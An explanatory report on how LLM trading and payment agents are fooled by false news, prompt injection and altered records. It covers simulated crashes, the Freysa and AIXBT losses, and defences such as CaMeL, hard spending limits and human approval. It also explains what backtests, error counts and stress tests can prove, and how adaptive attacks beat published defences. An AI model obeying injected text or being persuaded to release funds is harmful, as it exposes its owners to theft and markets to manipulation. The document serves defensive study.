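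Luna was more careful with other famous hoaxes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost an estimated $136 billion. When shown that report or a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and nearly always explained that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when shown the 2013 hoax, but in 96% when the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". It had apparently recognised the old hoax rather than judged whether the claim was credible.

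The researchers then put agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market for one stock. On its own, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 agents based on DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 400, it fell that much in every run. The average investor in the larger group lost 5.2% of their holding, or about $1,560 on $30,000. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the fall was spread over several minutes.

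The quantitative funds sold together in 2007 without an attacker prompting them. In this simulation, an outsider could start the selling with one post and profit by betting against the stock beforehand.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, and every agent made a decision every four minutes. When the agents' intervals varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%. Real agents with different owners and instructions would probably vary at least that much.

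### False records inside the agent's own system

The largest loss in the three trading studies was unrelated to news. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed the October 2025 market for about 100 large American stocks, gave each agent $5,000 and left out trading fees. Some agents chose their own steps, and others followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order placement. The study does not name the agents' language model, but any model it used is now more than a year old.

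In one experiment, the software kept falsely reporting that a fixed-sequence agent owned a stock, so the agent kept selling it. Because the account allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, the agent built up a very large bet against a rising market. It lost 61% of its money in a month.

The researchers caused this loss by altering data inside the operator's system. A real attacker would have to break into that system, so an outsider could not cause the same loss just by publishing text. The researchers also tested prompt injection by rewriting the agent's instructions directly. This cut one agent's monthly return from 7.8% to 0.9%, but the test doesn't measure how well instructions hidden in a web page would work.

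The false news test is closer to what an outsider could do, and its effects were less dramatic. The agent that chose its own steps earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news, a difference of about $317. The fixed-sequence agent earned 5.8% with false news, more than the 0.9% it earned in a clean run of another experiment. False account records also raised one agent's return, from 7.8% to 9.8%, because they led it to keep buying a stock that rose. One month of returns is too little to measure the harm from an attack, since luck can easily hide or exaggerate it.

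The 61% loss is still a useful warning because an ordinary software fault could produce the same false record. In another experiment, an agent sold all its Apple shares but still counted them as holdings a day later. Comparing the agent's records with the broker's before each order would catch both mistakes with little effort.

### Losses with real money

The best-known losses by language-model agents involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are usually irreversible. In November 2024, players of an online game paid for each message they sent to an agent named Freysa, trying to persuade it to release a prize fund despite its instructions never to do so. After 481 failed attempts, one player misled the agent about what its payment function did and won about $47,000. The case shows that persuasion can defeat an instruction to a model, but because the agent's makers invited the attack, it doesn't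 show how often thieves succeed against ordinary payment agents.

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency, sent away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its developer said that an intruder had given the agent orders through its control panel, rather than tricking the model through its normal inputs. A better model would therefore not have prevented the loss, but a transfer limit enforced outside the control panel might have.

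### Training and filters

Training models to resist hidden instructions barely inconveniences users and, judging by Anthropic's figures, appears to have helped a great deal. Training helps less against false information, because a model may find nothing that contradicts a false report. It can then only learn to be more suspicious of such reports in general. Luna's caution about the 2013 hoax would also have delayed a sale if the explosions had been real.

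A filter can scan incoming text for signs of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. But a false news story contains no instruction to detect, and a stricter filter removes more genuine messages.

More agents can help if they have different roles. Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents study the company's finances, its price patterns and the mood of the market, and another agent combine their views for the trader. False reports changed 9% of the trader's decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. When three analysts debated the news instead, the figure was 74%, because they ended up agreeing on the same false story. The first arrangement needs several model calls for every decision, and it may also ignore true news. The test could hardly reveal that problem, because only one of its eight stocks led to a trade when there was no attack.

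### Waiting for a second source

An agent can avoid many hoaxes by waiting for confirmation, but it then reacts late to true reports. Let f be the share of unconfirmed reports that are false, F the loss from acting on a false one, and D the cost of the delay when a report is true. Waiting is worthwhile when

f > D / (D + F)

If acting on a false report costs $1,500 and waiting when the report is true costs $500, the agent should wait if more than a quarter of such reports are false. An attacker can raise that share by publishing more false reports.

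In the simulated market, requiring a second source eliminated the effect of the false headline. The protection was weaker when the second source merely copied the first. When the copy deceived half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking who published a report is not enough either, because the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

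### Separating reading from paying

A stronger defence against prompt injection is to let only a model that cannot make payments read untrusted text. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan, such as "find the amount on this invoice and pay the supplier". A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each value came from before it sends money. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the invoice.

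Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent sometimes has to read a document before it can choose its next step. For example, an owner who tells the agent to "do whatever this email asks" is letting the email's author give it instructions.

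Separating the model that reads an invoice from the software that pays it does not protect against false information in the invoice. If a thief has inflated the amount, the model will extract that amount correctly and the software will pay it, unless another rule stops the payment.

### Limits the model cannot change

Limits on an agent's authority work against both false information and prompt injection because they apply whatever the agent's reason for acting. Suppose a company's agent pays 200 invoices a month and can spend at most $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. If staff compare the payments with the company's orders every three days, a thief can take no more than $6,000 between checks, however convincing the deception. If 20 of the invoices exceed $500 and each takes $4 of staff time to approve, the limit costs $80 a month. Allowing the agent to pay only bank accounts that staff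 have already verified would prevent most thefts, but would delay payment to every new supplier.

The limits must be enforced by software outside the model, because the same manipulation that gets a model to make a payment can get it to ignore a rule. Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven released trading systems enforced a position limit or a cap on losses this way. One system's paper described a risk-management agent that was missing from the system's code. The systems also had no connection to a broker, so anyone who adds one would have to add the limits too. American rules already require brokers with direct access to markets to block orders above set credit or capital limits, and European rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

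Zhao and colleagues tested a combination of a filter and rules that allowed each action, blocked it or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. It very rarely interrupted ordinary office tasks, sending eight of 899 actions to a person and blocking one. However, the researchers had written seven of the rules for the same kinds of attack they then tested, and those rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. A company with more to protect would need more rules and would probably see more interruptions.

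Trading limits need particular care when many agents hold the same stock. In the simulated market, a rule that froze orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall reduced the average drop after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But it also caused false alarms, halting a group of 400 agents in a calm hour an average of 0.6 times if they used DeepSeek and 2.4 times if they used Gemini.

A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss also helped. But a limit that triggered a sale of the agent's shares after the same loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Hall saw the same danger in similar loss limits.

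### Approval by a person

Human approval works best for rare, costly actions, such as the first payment to a new account, because people tend to stop reading requests that come too often.

The person approving a payment also needs information that the attacker did not supply. If an agent treats a forged email as real, its summary will repeat the false information, and a manager who reads only the summary will probably approve the payment. Calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records would expose the fraud. The call might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for a $50,000 payment but not for a $50 one.

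Trading leaves less time for such checks. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) stresses the ability to undo actions that no person reviews in advance. A bank can sometimes hold a payment for a day before releasing it, but an investor usually cannot cancel a completed share sale. A trading agent therefore depends more on limits set beforehand.

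## What error counts and backtests can establish

Limits on payments and trades cap the damage from a mistake, but a firm still needs to know roughly how often its system makes one. It can estimate this by running the system many times and counting the errors. This works well for common failures, but rare ones take far more runs to measure, and a trading strategy may never produce enough data.

### What a clean test proves

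Suppose a payment agent handles n test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have made at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

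| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that completed all 26 sound airline tasks in the Princeton study could still fail on one task in nine. The invoice agent, which breaks even at 99.75% success, would need to process 1,200 payments without an error to show that it meets that rate. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 payments, it would need to process about 300,000 without an error.

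A single failure makes the test much longer. The upper limit after one failure is about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 474,000 trials in all to support the same claim. A second failure raises the total to about 630,000.

If a system rarely failed to begin with, a clean test is also weak evidence that it has improved. Suppose a bank's old agent failed on one payment in 1,000, and the bank thinks the updated agent is equally likely to fail at that rate or at one in 2,000. After 520 clean payments, the probability that the agent has not improved falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, it would fall to 7%. Kaur chose 520 because that is the number of harmful requests in AdvBench, a public set for testing chatbots. Kaur concludes that existing safety tests are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare,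 catastrophic ones.

### How the assumptions fail

The 3/n limit assumes independent trials. Suppose the 300,000 test invoices come from 300 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, so the upper limit for invoices from new suppliers is 1% instead of 0.001%.

Language models fail in clusters. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came when one fraction in it was 2/7. Rerunning the same cases reveals little about clusters that the test has missed. For example, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers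 from each model using only 90 prompts.

Failures can also cluster in time, as when a corrupted record spoils every later step. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a tester who suspects such clustering should sometimes be less confident in a system after a run with no failures than after a run with a few. A run with no failures could come from a reliable system or from one that fails rarely but in long bursts, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

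The test cases must also resemble those the system will receive in use. Testers usually take them from past records, which go out of date when customers or the economy change. Thieves make the problem worse by sending the kinds of cases the system handles badly.

The system must also stay the same. A bank that handles 1,000 invoices a day would need 300 days to process 300,000 without an error, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model. A change to the instructions or the surrounding software can matter as much as a new model.

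Finally, someone must notice the errors. If checkers catch only a share d of failures, a clean test limits the true failure rate to

3 / (d × n)

If checks catch only a fifth of the agent's errors, 300,000 trials with no detected error show only that the agent fails on fewer than one invoice in 20,000. A lender almost never finds out that it refused a good borrower, so no number of apparently clean decisions can put an upper limit on how often it makes that error.

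People also have to agree on what counts as an error. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, while Gemma gave almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The comparison between the two models therefore depended on which of these counted as failures. A bank must likewise decide whether to count it as an error when its agent unnecessarily sends a simple case to staff.

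### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean test could do to show that software met such a standard. For an observer who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure

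chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%. The same formula applies roughly to payments. After 10,000 clean payments, such an observer should give the next 1,000 a 91% chance of all being clean, and the next 10,000 only a 50% chance. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

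Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

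Fixing errors along the way does not shorten the test enough, because the most frequent errors appear first and each remaining one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one program's first six errors and estimated that the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years.

Financial firms rarely need such extreme reliability, and they can test faster. An aircraft's control software may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up within one flight. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible when a system receives few inputs and can process each one quickly in a test. A bank can run 300,000 invoices through many copies of an agent in parallel. At ten cents a run, the computing would cost $30,000, but having staff check every result at $4 each would cost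 $1.2 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test setup could be trusted to detect errors. They also rejected the idea, attributed to them by others, that a single numerical limit applies to what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

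### Testing where failures are likely

A tester who knows roughly where a system fails can measure a low failure rate with fewer runs. Suppose an agent handles a bank's invoices, 1% of which are in a foreign currency, and makes nearly all its mistakes on those. If it fails on 1% of foreign invoices, a test on 10,000 ordinary invoices would include about 100 foreign ones and produce about one mistake. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 invoices foreign, the agent makes about 50 mistakes. Foreign invoices are now 50 times as common as in real work, so each mistake counts as one-fiftieth of a mistake. The estimated failure rate is still about 1 in 10,000, but it is much more precise because it is based on about 50 mistakes instead of one.

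Kim and colleagues automated the search for inputs on which a model is likely to fail. Their software started with random versions of a maths problem, noted which ones the model got wrong and sampled more like them. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. In the other cases, the reduction was at most about 17 times, and sometimes there was none.

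The method also distinguished between models that ordinary tests would rate as equal. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, although both scored above 99.9%. But the search covers only the variations the tester thought to include, and setting the weights requires knowing how common each type of case is in real use, which nobody knows in advance when adversaries choose the cases.

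### What earlier evidence can add

Testers seldom know nothing about a system before the test starts. Suppose an assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that an agent's failure rate is practically zero. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that otherwise the rate is just above the acceptable limit p, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the agent is good enough is

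θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / p

For a limit of one failure in 100,000, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 75,000 trials without a failure. One who starts with 50% needs about 294,000, and one who starts with 10% needs about 514,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

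The saving is justified only if there are good reasons for the initial confidence. Engineers can justify great confidence in a simple program that blocks payments above $500 by inspecting it, but they can't inspect a language model in the same way. A developer's good record provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone who started with no opinion should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. That probability is 86% after five successes and takes 18 to reach 95%.

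Evidence about an old version can carry over to a new one, but even small doubts about whether the new version is as safe can greatly increase the testing needed. In one example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, because the old version's record doesn't show whether the update made the car worse.

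A firm can also collect evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that limit a vehicle's early use and extend it as the vehicle builds a record of safe operation. A bank could do the same by starting an agent on small, reversible payments. The evidence from these payments would apply to large ones only if the agent handles both in the same way.

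### The Basel test of a bank's loss estimates

Bank supervisors have used a formal error count since the 1990s. Every day, a large bank's model estimates its value at risk (VaR), a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank's holdings lose $12 million the next day, that is a breach. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *MAR99 Application guidance*, part of the international rules for banks, supervisors count the breaches over the latest 250 trading days. A correct model should average 2.5 breaches over that period.

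If breaches are independent, the chance of exactly k from a correct model is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The rules divide the results into three zones. In the green zone, the bank multiplies its VaR by three to help set the capital it must hold against trading losses. In the yellow zone, the multiplier generally rises to between 3.4 and 3.85, and in the red zone it rises to four.

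| How often the bank's losses really exceed the estimate | Green (0–4 breaches) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (correct model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% of days | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the intended breach rate stays inside it about 44% of the time. The test is better at catching large errors than small ones. If trading results follow a bell curve, an estimate only 12% too low doubles the breach rate.

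No single cut-off would avoid both kinds of mistake, so the Committee uses a yellow zone, where the bank can argue that its model is sound. A longer test would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a correct model would have 15 or more breaches about 8% of the time, and a model with twice the intended breach rate would have fewer than 15 about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank's holdings, its model and the market would all have changed by the end.

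The count also treats a loss just above the estimate the same as one ten times larger. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advises supervisors to look at the size of each breach as well.

### The breaches of March 2020

The calculation assumes that breaches on different days are independent. When markets fell at the start of the pandemic, many banks had clusters of breaches at the same time. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study by Federal Reserve staff, counted 57 breaches at nine of the largest American banks in the first quarter of 2020. Correct models would have produced five or six in total. The banks averaged 6.3 each, enough to put a bank in the yellow zone after a single quarter.

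To test whether the breaches came from faults in the banks' models, the researchers applied several standard models to a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best had six breaches in the quarter, and the worst had 11. Even the best model, which raises its estimate after volatile days, reacted too weakly to sudden changes because it was fitted to earlier data. The researchers concluded that unusual markets caused most of the breaches.

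Without intervention, the breaches would have raised the capital that American banks must hold against trading losses by about $3.3 billion, or roughly 10%. American regulators first froze the multipliers and later excluded every breach between 6 and 27 March. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) also let banks offset the effect. Regulators feared that banks would cut lending and trading during the crisis if they suddenly had to hold more capital.

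That was a sensible reason not to penalise the banks, but it does not make their estimates more reliable. Since all the models failed in the same weeks, the fact that a bank did no worse than its peers can't show that its estimate was good enough to rely on. Abboud and colleagues also point out that the largest banks made money overall from trading that month. The test leaves out profits from new trades because it assumes that a bank's holdings stay fixed overnight and through the next day.

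### The best of many worthless strategies

The Basel test checks one model against results that arrive after the model has made its estimates. A firm that develops a trading strategy usually tries many versions on the same past data and keeps the best, which makes luck look like skill. A strategy with five settings, each with four possible values, already has 1,024 versions. Software that writes and tests its own trading ideas can try many more.

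The usual score for a strategy is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio differs from zero by chance. Over T years, the typical error in an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√T. If a firm tests N independent worthless strategies, the expected best result is approximately

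SR₀ = (1/√T) × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(eN))]

where e is 2.718 and z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of outcomes below it. For 100 strategies and five years of data, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and SR₀ is 1.13. A firm would therefore expect its best strategy to look quite good even if none of the 100 had any value.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It measures how confident a firm can be that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds SR₀, the result expected from luck and repeated attempts. If returns follow a bell curve and the daily Sharpe ratio is small, it is approximately

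deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √T]

where SR is the measured annual ratio and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The full formula also adjusts for returns that are lopsided or have more extreme values than a bell curve.

Suppose a firm's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years.

| Strategies tried | Expected best if all are worthless | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
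|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

The backtest is identical in every row. With a threshold of 95%, the firm would accept the strategy if it was the best of ten and reject it if it was the best of 100. An investor who sees only the winning backtest cannot make the correction, because it depends on how many failures the firm discarded. A hundred slight variations on one idea are less likely to produce a good backtest by luck than a hundred unrelated ideas, so even an honest firm has to estimate how many independent attempts its trials amount to.

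Setting some data aside for a final test helps if the firm uses that data only once. If the firm adjusts the strategy after each disappointing result and tests it again, the final test becomes part of the search for a strategy.

### Language models that know how the past turned out

Language models bring another problem, because their training data may describe the period a backtest covers. Suppose a firm tests a model trained in 2025 by asking whether to buy airline shares in February 2020. The model may advise against it because it was trained on accounts of the pandemic, and the firm could mistake this for forecasting skill. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, which means using information that nobody had at the time.

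Telling the model to ignore later events may not work, because nobody can check what it draws on. Removing names and dates helps only if the model can't recognise the event from the remaining details. A cleaner test uses only events after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data end.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) compared forecasts from before and after the cutoff for a model that used companies' statements to investors to predict how much the companies would invest. Before the cutoff, the forecasts were more strongly related to actual investment when the model was more likely to have memorised the outcome. After the cutoff, this extra effect was no longer statistically detectable, but the test could hardly have detected it because the measure of memorisation was almost zero for every company. The forecasts still had some value in that period.

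*DatedGPT* (2026) took a more direct approach and trained a series of small language models, each only on text from before a fixed date. Forecasts that could benefit from later knowledge looked better than forecasts free of look-ahead bias by more than ten standard errors, far too much to attribute to chance. Training this way prevents look-ahead bias, but it is expensive to repeat for a large model, and a small model's results may not apply to the one a firm wants to use.

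The bias from training on later data varies between models. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on financial time series instead of text, in 14 stock markets and at four forecast horizons. Later data had more mixed effects on the forecasts of models trained on global data or with extra economic factors. A firm therefore can't measure the bias in one model and subtract it from another model's results.

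Results can improve after the cutoff. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to pick shares based on analysts' reports, and the picks did better after the cutoff than over the full sample. When the models read only the parts about company strategy, the difference in returns between their highest- and lowest-ranked shares ranged from 1.81% to 5.28% across models. This is evidence that memory did not produce the whole result. But the cutoffs were in April and June 2024 and the study appeared in February 2025, so the period that memory could not have affected lasted well under a year.

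Every new model makes this shortage of data worse. If a firm switches to a model trained on data up to last month, almost all of the history it used to test the old model becomes suspect, because the new model may have seen it in training.

### Live trading contests

Several research groups avoid look-ahead bias by having AI agents trade as prices arrive. *When Agents Trade* (2025) gave every agent the same starting capital and had it trade at a fixed time each day. Its contest had been running for two months at publication. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days and found that high scores on ordinary tests did not carry over to trading. *StockBench* (2025) simulated several months of trading on data too recent for the models to have learned, and found that high scores on tests of financial knowledge did not carry over either. In *AI-Trader* (2025), which covered American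 shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrency, most agents had poor returns and managed risk badly.

These contests are too short to identify a skilled trader. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of S will, after T years, have an average result about S√T standard errors above zero. Researchers usually require two standard errors, so the time needed is roughly

T = 4 / S²

A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and even then it has only a 50% chance of passing. One with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years.

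An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of data has a typical error of about 2.4. If ten worthless agents entered a two-month contest, the winner's ratio would average about 3.9, by the same formula as for backtests. That is far above the 1.5 in the earlier example, which came from five years of data. Comparing agents can remove some of the noise, because they all face the same market. But the ranking may still reflect that particular market, and *AI-Trader* found that results depended heavily on market conditions.

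A short trading contest is better at revealing an agent's bad habits than its ability to make money. If an agent puts its whole account into one stock, ignores a loss limit or orders shares it can't pay for, an observer can see that on the first day, whether or not the trade is profitable. A two-month trial can therefore give a firm good reason to reject an agent, but much less reason to choose the winner.

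## What stress tests and simulated attacks can establish

Error counts and trading contests cover only the conditions that occur during the test, so a bank has to create any other conditions it wants to examine. To learn how its credit model would perform in a recession, it can run a stress test, which puts a system under deliberately severe or unusual conditions. To learn whether a thief could trick its payment agent, it can run a simulated attack, in which testers play the part of the thief.

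### Rates, scenarios and weaknesses

Suppose a bank runs its payment agent on 10,000 invoices picked at random from its ordinary work, and the agent gets 20 wrong. The bank can expect a failure rate of about 0.2% on similar invoices. It then runs another 1,000 invoices with the supplier database switched off, and the agent gets 300 wrong. That 30% applies only to such an outage. To estimate its overall losses, the bank also needs to know how often outages happen, which the stress test can't tell it:

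expected loss = Σ P(scenario) × average loss in that scenario

The agent's overall failure rate is about 0.23% if the database is down for one invoice in 1,000, and about 0.5% if it is down for one in 100. The overall rate should also include scenarios that nobody at the bank has thought of.

Next, testers spend a week trying to trick the agent, and one of their 400 forged emails works. This proves that the agent has a weakness, but it doesn't mean thieves will succeed once in 400 tries, since a thief who finds the email that works will keep sending it. If all 400 had failed, the bank would know only that these testers could not trick the agent in a week. Similarly, the repaired Go program KataGo withstood its original adversary only until that adversary had more training.

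Stress tests are most useful when real events resemble the scenario tested. Energy prices rose sharply after war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026. In July, the Bank of England could point to past stress tests as evidence that British banks could absorb a severe energy shock and keep lending. Those results would be a poor guide to a cyberattack that shut down several banks at once.

### How bad conditions would have to get

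A lender can also run a stress test backwards by working out how much worse conditions would have to get before it lost money. In the earlier lending example, a repaid loan earns $80 and a default costs $600, so the lender breaks even at a default rate of 11.8%.

| Predicted default rate | Rise in the odds of default that wipes out the profit |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 times |
| 8% | 1.5 times |
| 11% | 1.1 times |

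The odds of default were about 1.6 times as high for LendingClub's 2016 loans as for its 2013 loans. An increase of that size would make the loans in the bottom two rows unprofitable, but not those in the top row. For Fannie Mae's mortgages, the odds were about eight times as high for 2007 loans as for 2004 loans, an increase that would eliminate the profit in every row.

An ordinary stress test also has to convert a scenario such as "10% unemployment" into a number of defaults. This usually requires another model, fitted to past data that may not include such conditions. Government relief would probably have made that model's estimates inaccurate in 2020. Working backwards avoids this step, although someone still has to judge how likely a threefold rise in the odds is.

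### Testing on other years, places and crises

The simplest test for distribution shift is to train a model on earlier data and test it on later data. The training data has to be limited to what the lender would have known at the time. In January 2020, for example, a lender making three-year loans would have known the final outcomes only of loans made by January 2017. Training on later outcomes would introduce look-ahead bias.

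A lender can repeat the test from several starting dates, but it should look at the worst year as well as the average. A model that earns $25 per loan in nine years and loses $200 per loan in the tenth has an average profit of $2.50, but the loss in the tenth year might put the lender out of business.

Lenders can also test a model on a region left out of its training data. For example, they can train it on borrowers from 49 American states and test it on borrowers from the last one to see how well its rules carry over to a new place. But states go through the same national recessions, so repeating this for all 50 does not give 50 independent tests.

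Testing a model on a crisis left out of its training data comes closer to showing a lender how the model would do in a new crisis, but most lenders have data on only one or two. Once a lender adjusts its model after seeing how it did in 2008, that crisis is no longer a fair test. Even a model that passes may do badly in a different crisis, since the mortgage models that ranked borrowers well around 2008 did much worse in 2020.

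### Changing the inputs

Testers can also alter individual cases, for example by cutting every applicant's income by 10%, deleting a field or rewording an instruction. This works best when they know how the change should affect the output. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change an agent's decision, and a larger debt should not normally make a borrower look safer. But when testers invent an applicant, they can see what the model predicts but not whether that person would have repaid.

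If an applicant can change only a few inputs, the bank can sometimes try every combination. Suppose applicants can misstate three fields, each with 20 plausible values. Each application then has 8,000 versions, and a fast credit model can easily score all eight million versions for 1,000 applicants. If no version turns a refusal into an approval, the bank has much stronger evidence than a failed attack would give, because it has proved that none of these applicants could get a loan by misstating those fields within those ranges.

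Nobody can do the same for an agent that reads emails, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Testers can only sample or search a tiny fraction of them.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
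|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |

The top row uses the prompt injection success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in the *LivePI* tests, and the bottom row uses the rate reported for Claude Mythos 5 on coding tasks.

Real attempts are not independent. The 10.7% is an average over 169 different attacks, of which 18 worked. If each attack always has the same result, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it ten times still has a 10.7% chance of success. Someone who tries ten of the 50 email attacks, only one of which worked, has a 20% chance, and someone who knows about the weakness in group chats succeeds on the first attempt.

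Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances over time. A bank can lower those chances by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to three attempts has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit holds only if the bank notices the failures and the attacker can't open a new account.

### Attackers who adapt

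Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The papers introducing the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

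In the adaptive attacks, software proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. People also attacked some of the defences in a competition with more than 500 participants, and they succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed list of attacks had failed completely. Two defences that changed the text given to the model let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

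Testing against a fixed list of attacks is misleading because the list consists of attacks that worked on earlier systems. A developer can block every attack on the list without fixing the underlying weakness. Nasr and colleagues found that training models on known attacks did not reliably protect them from new ones.

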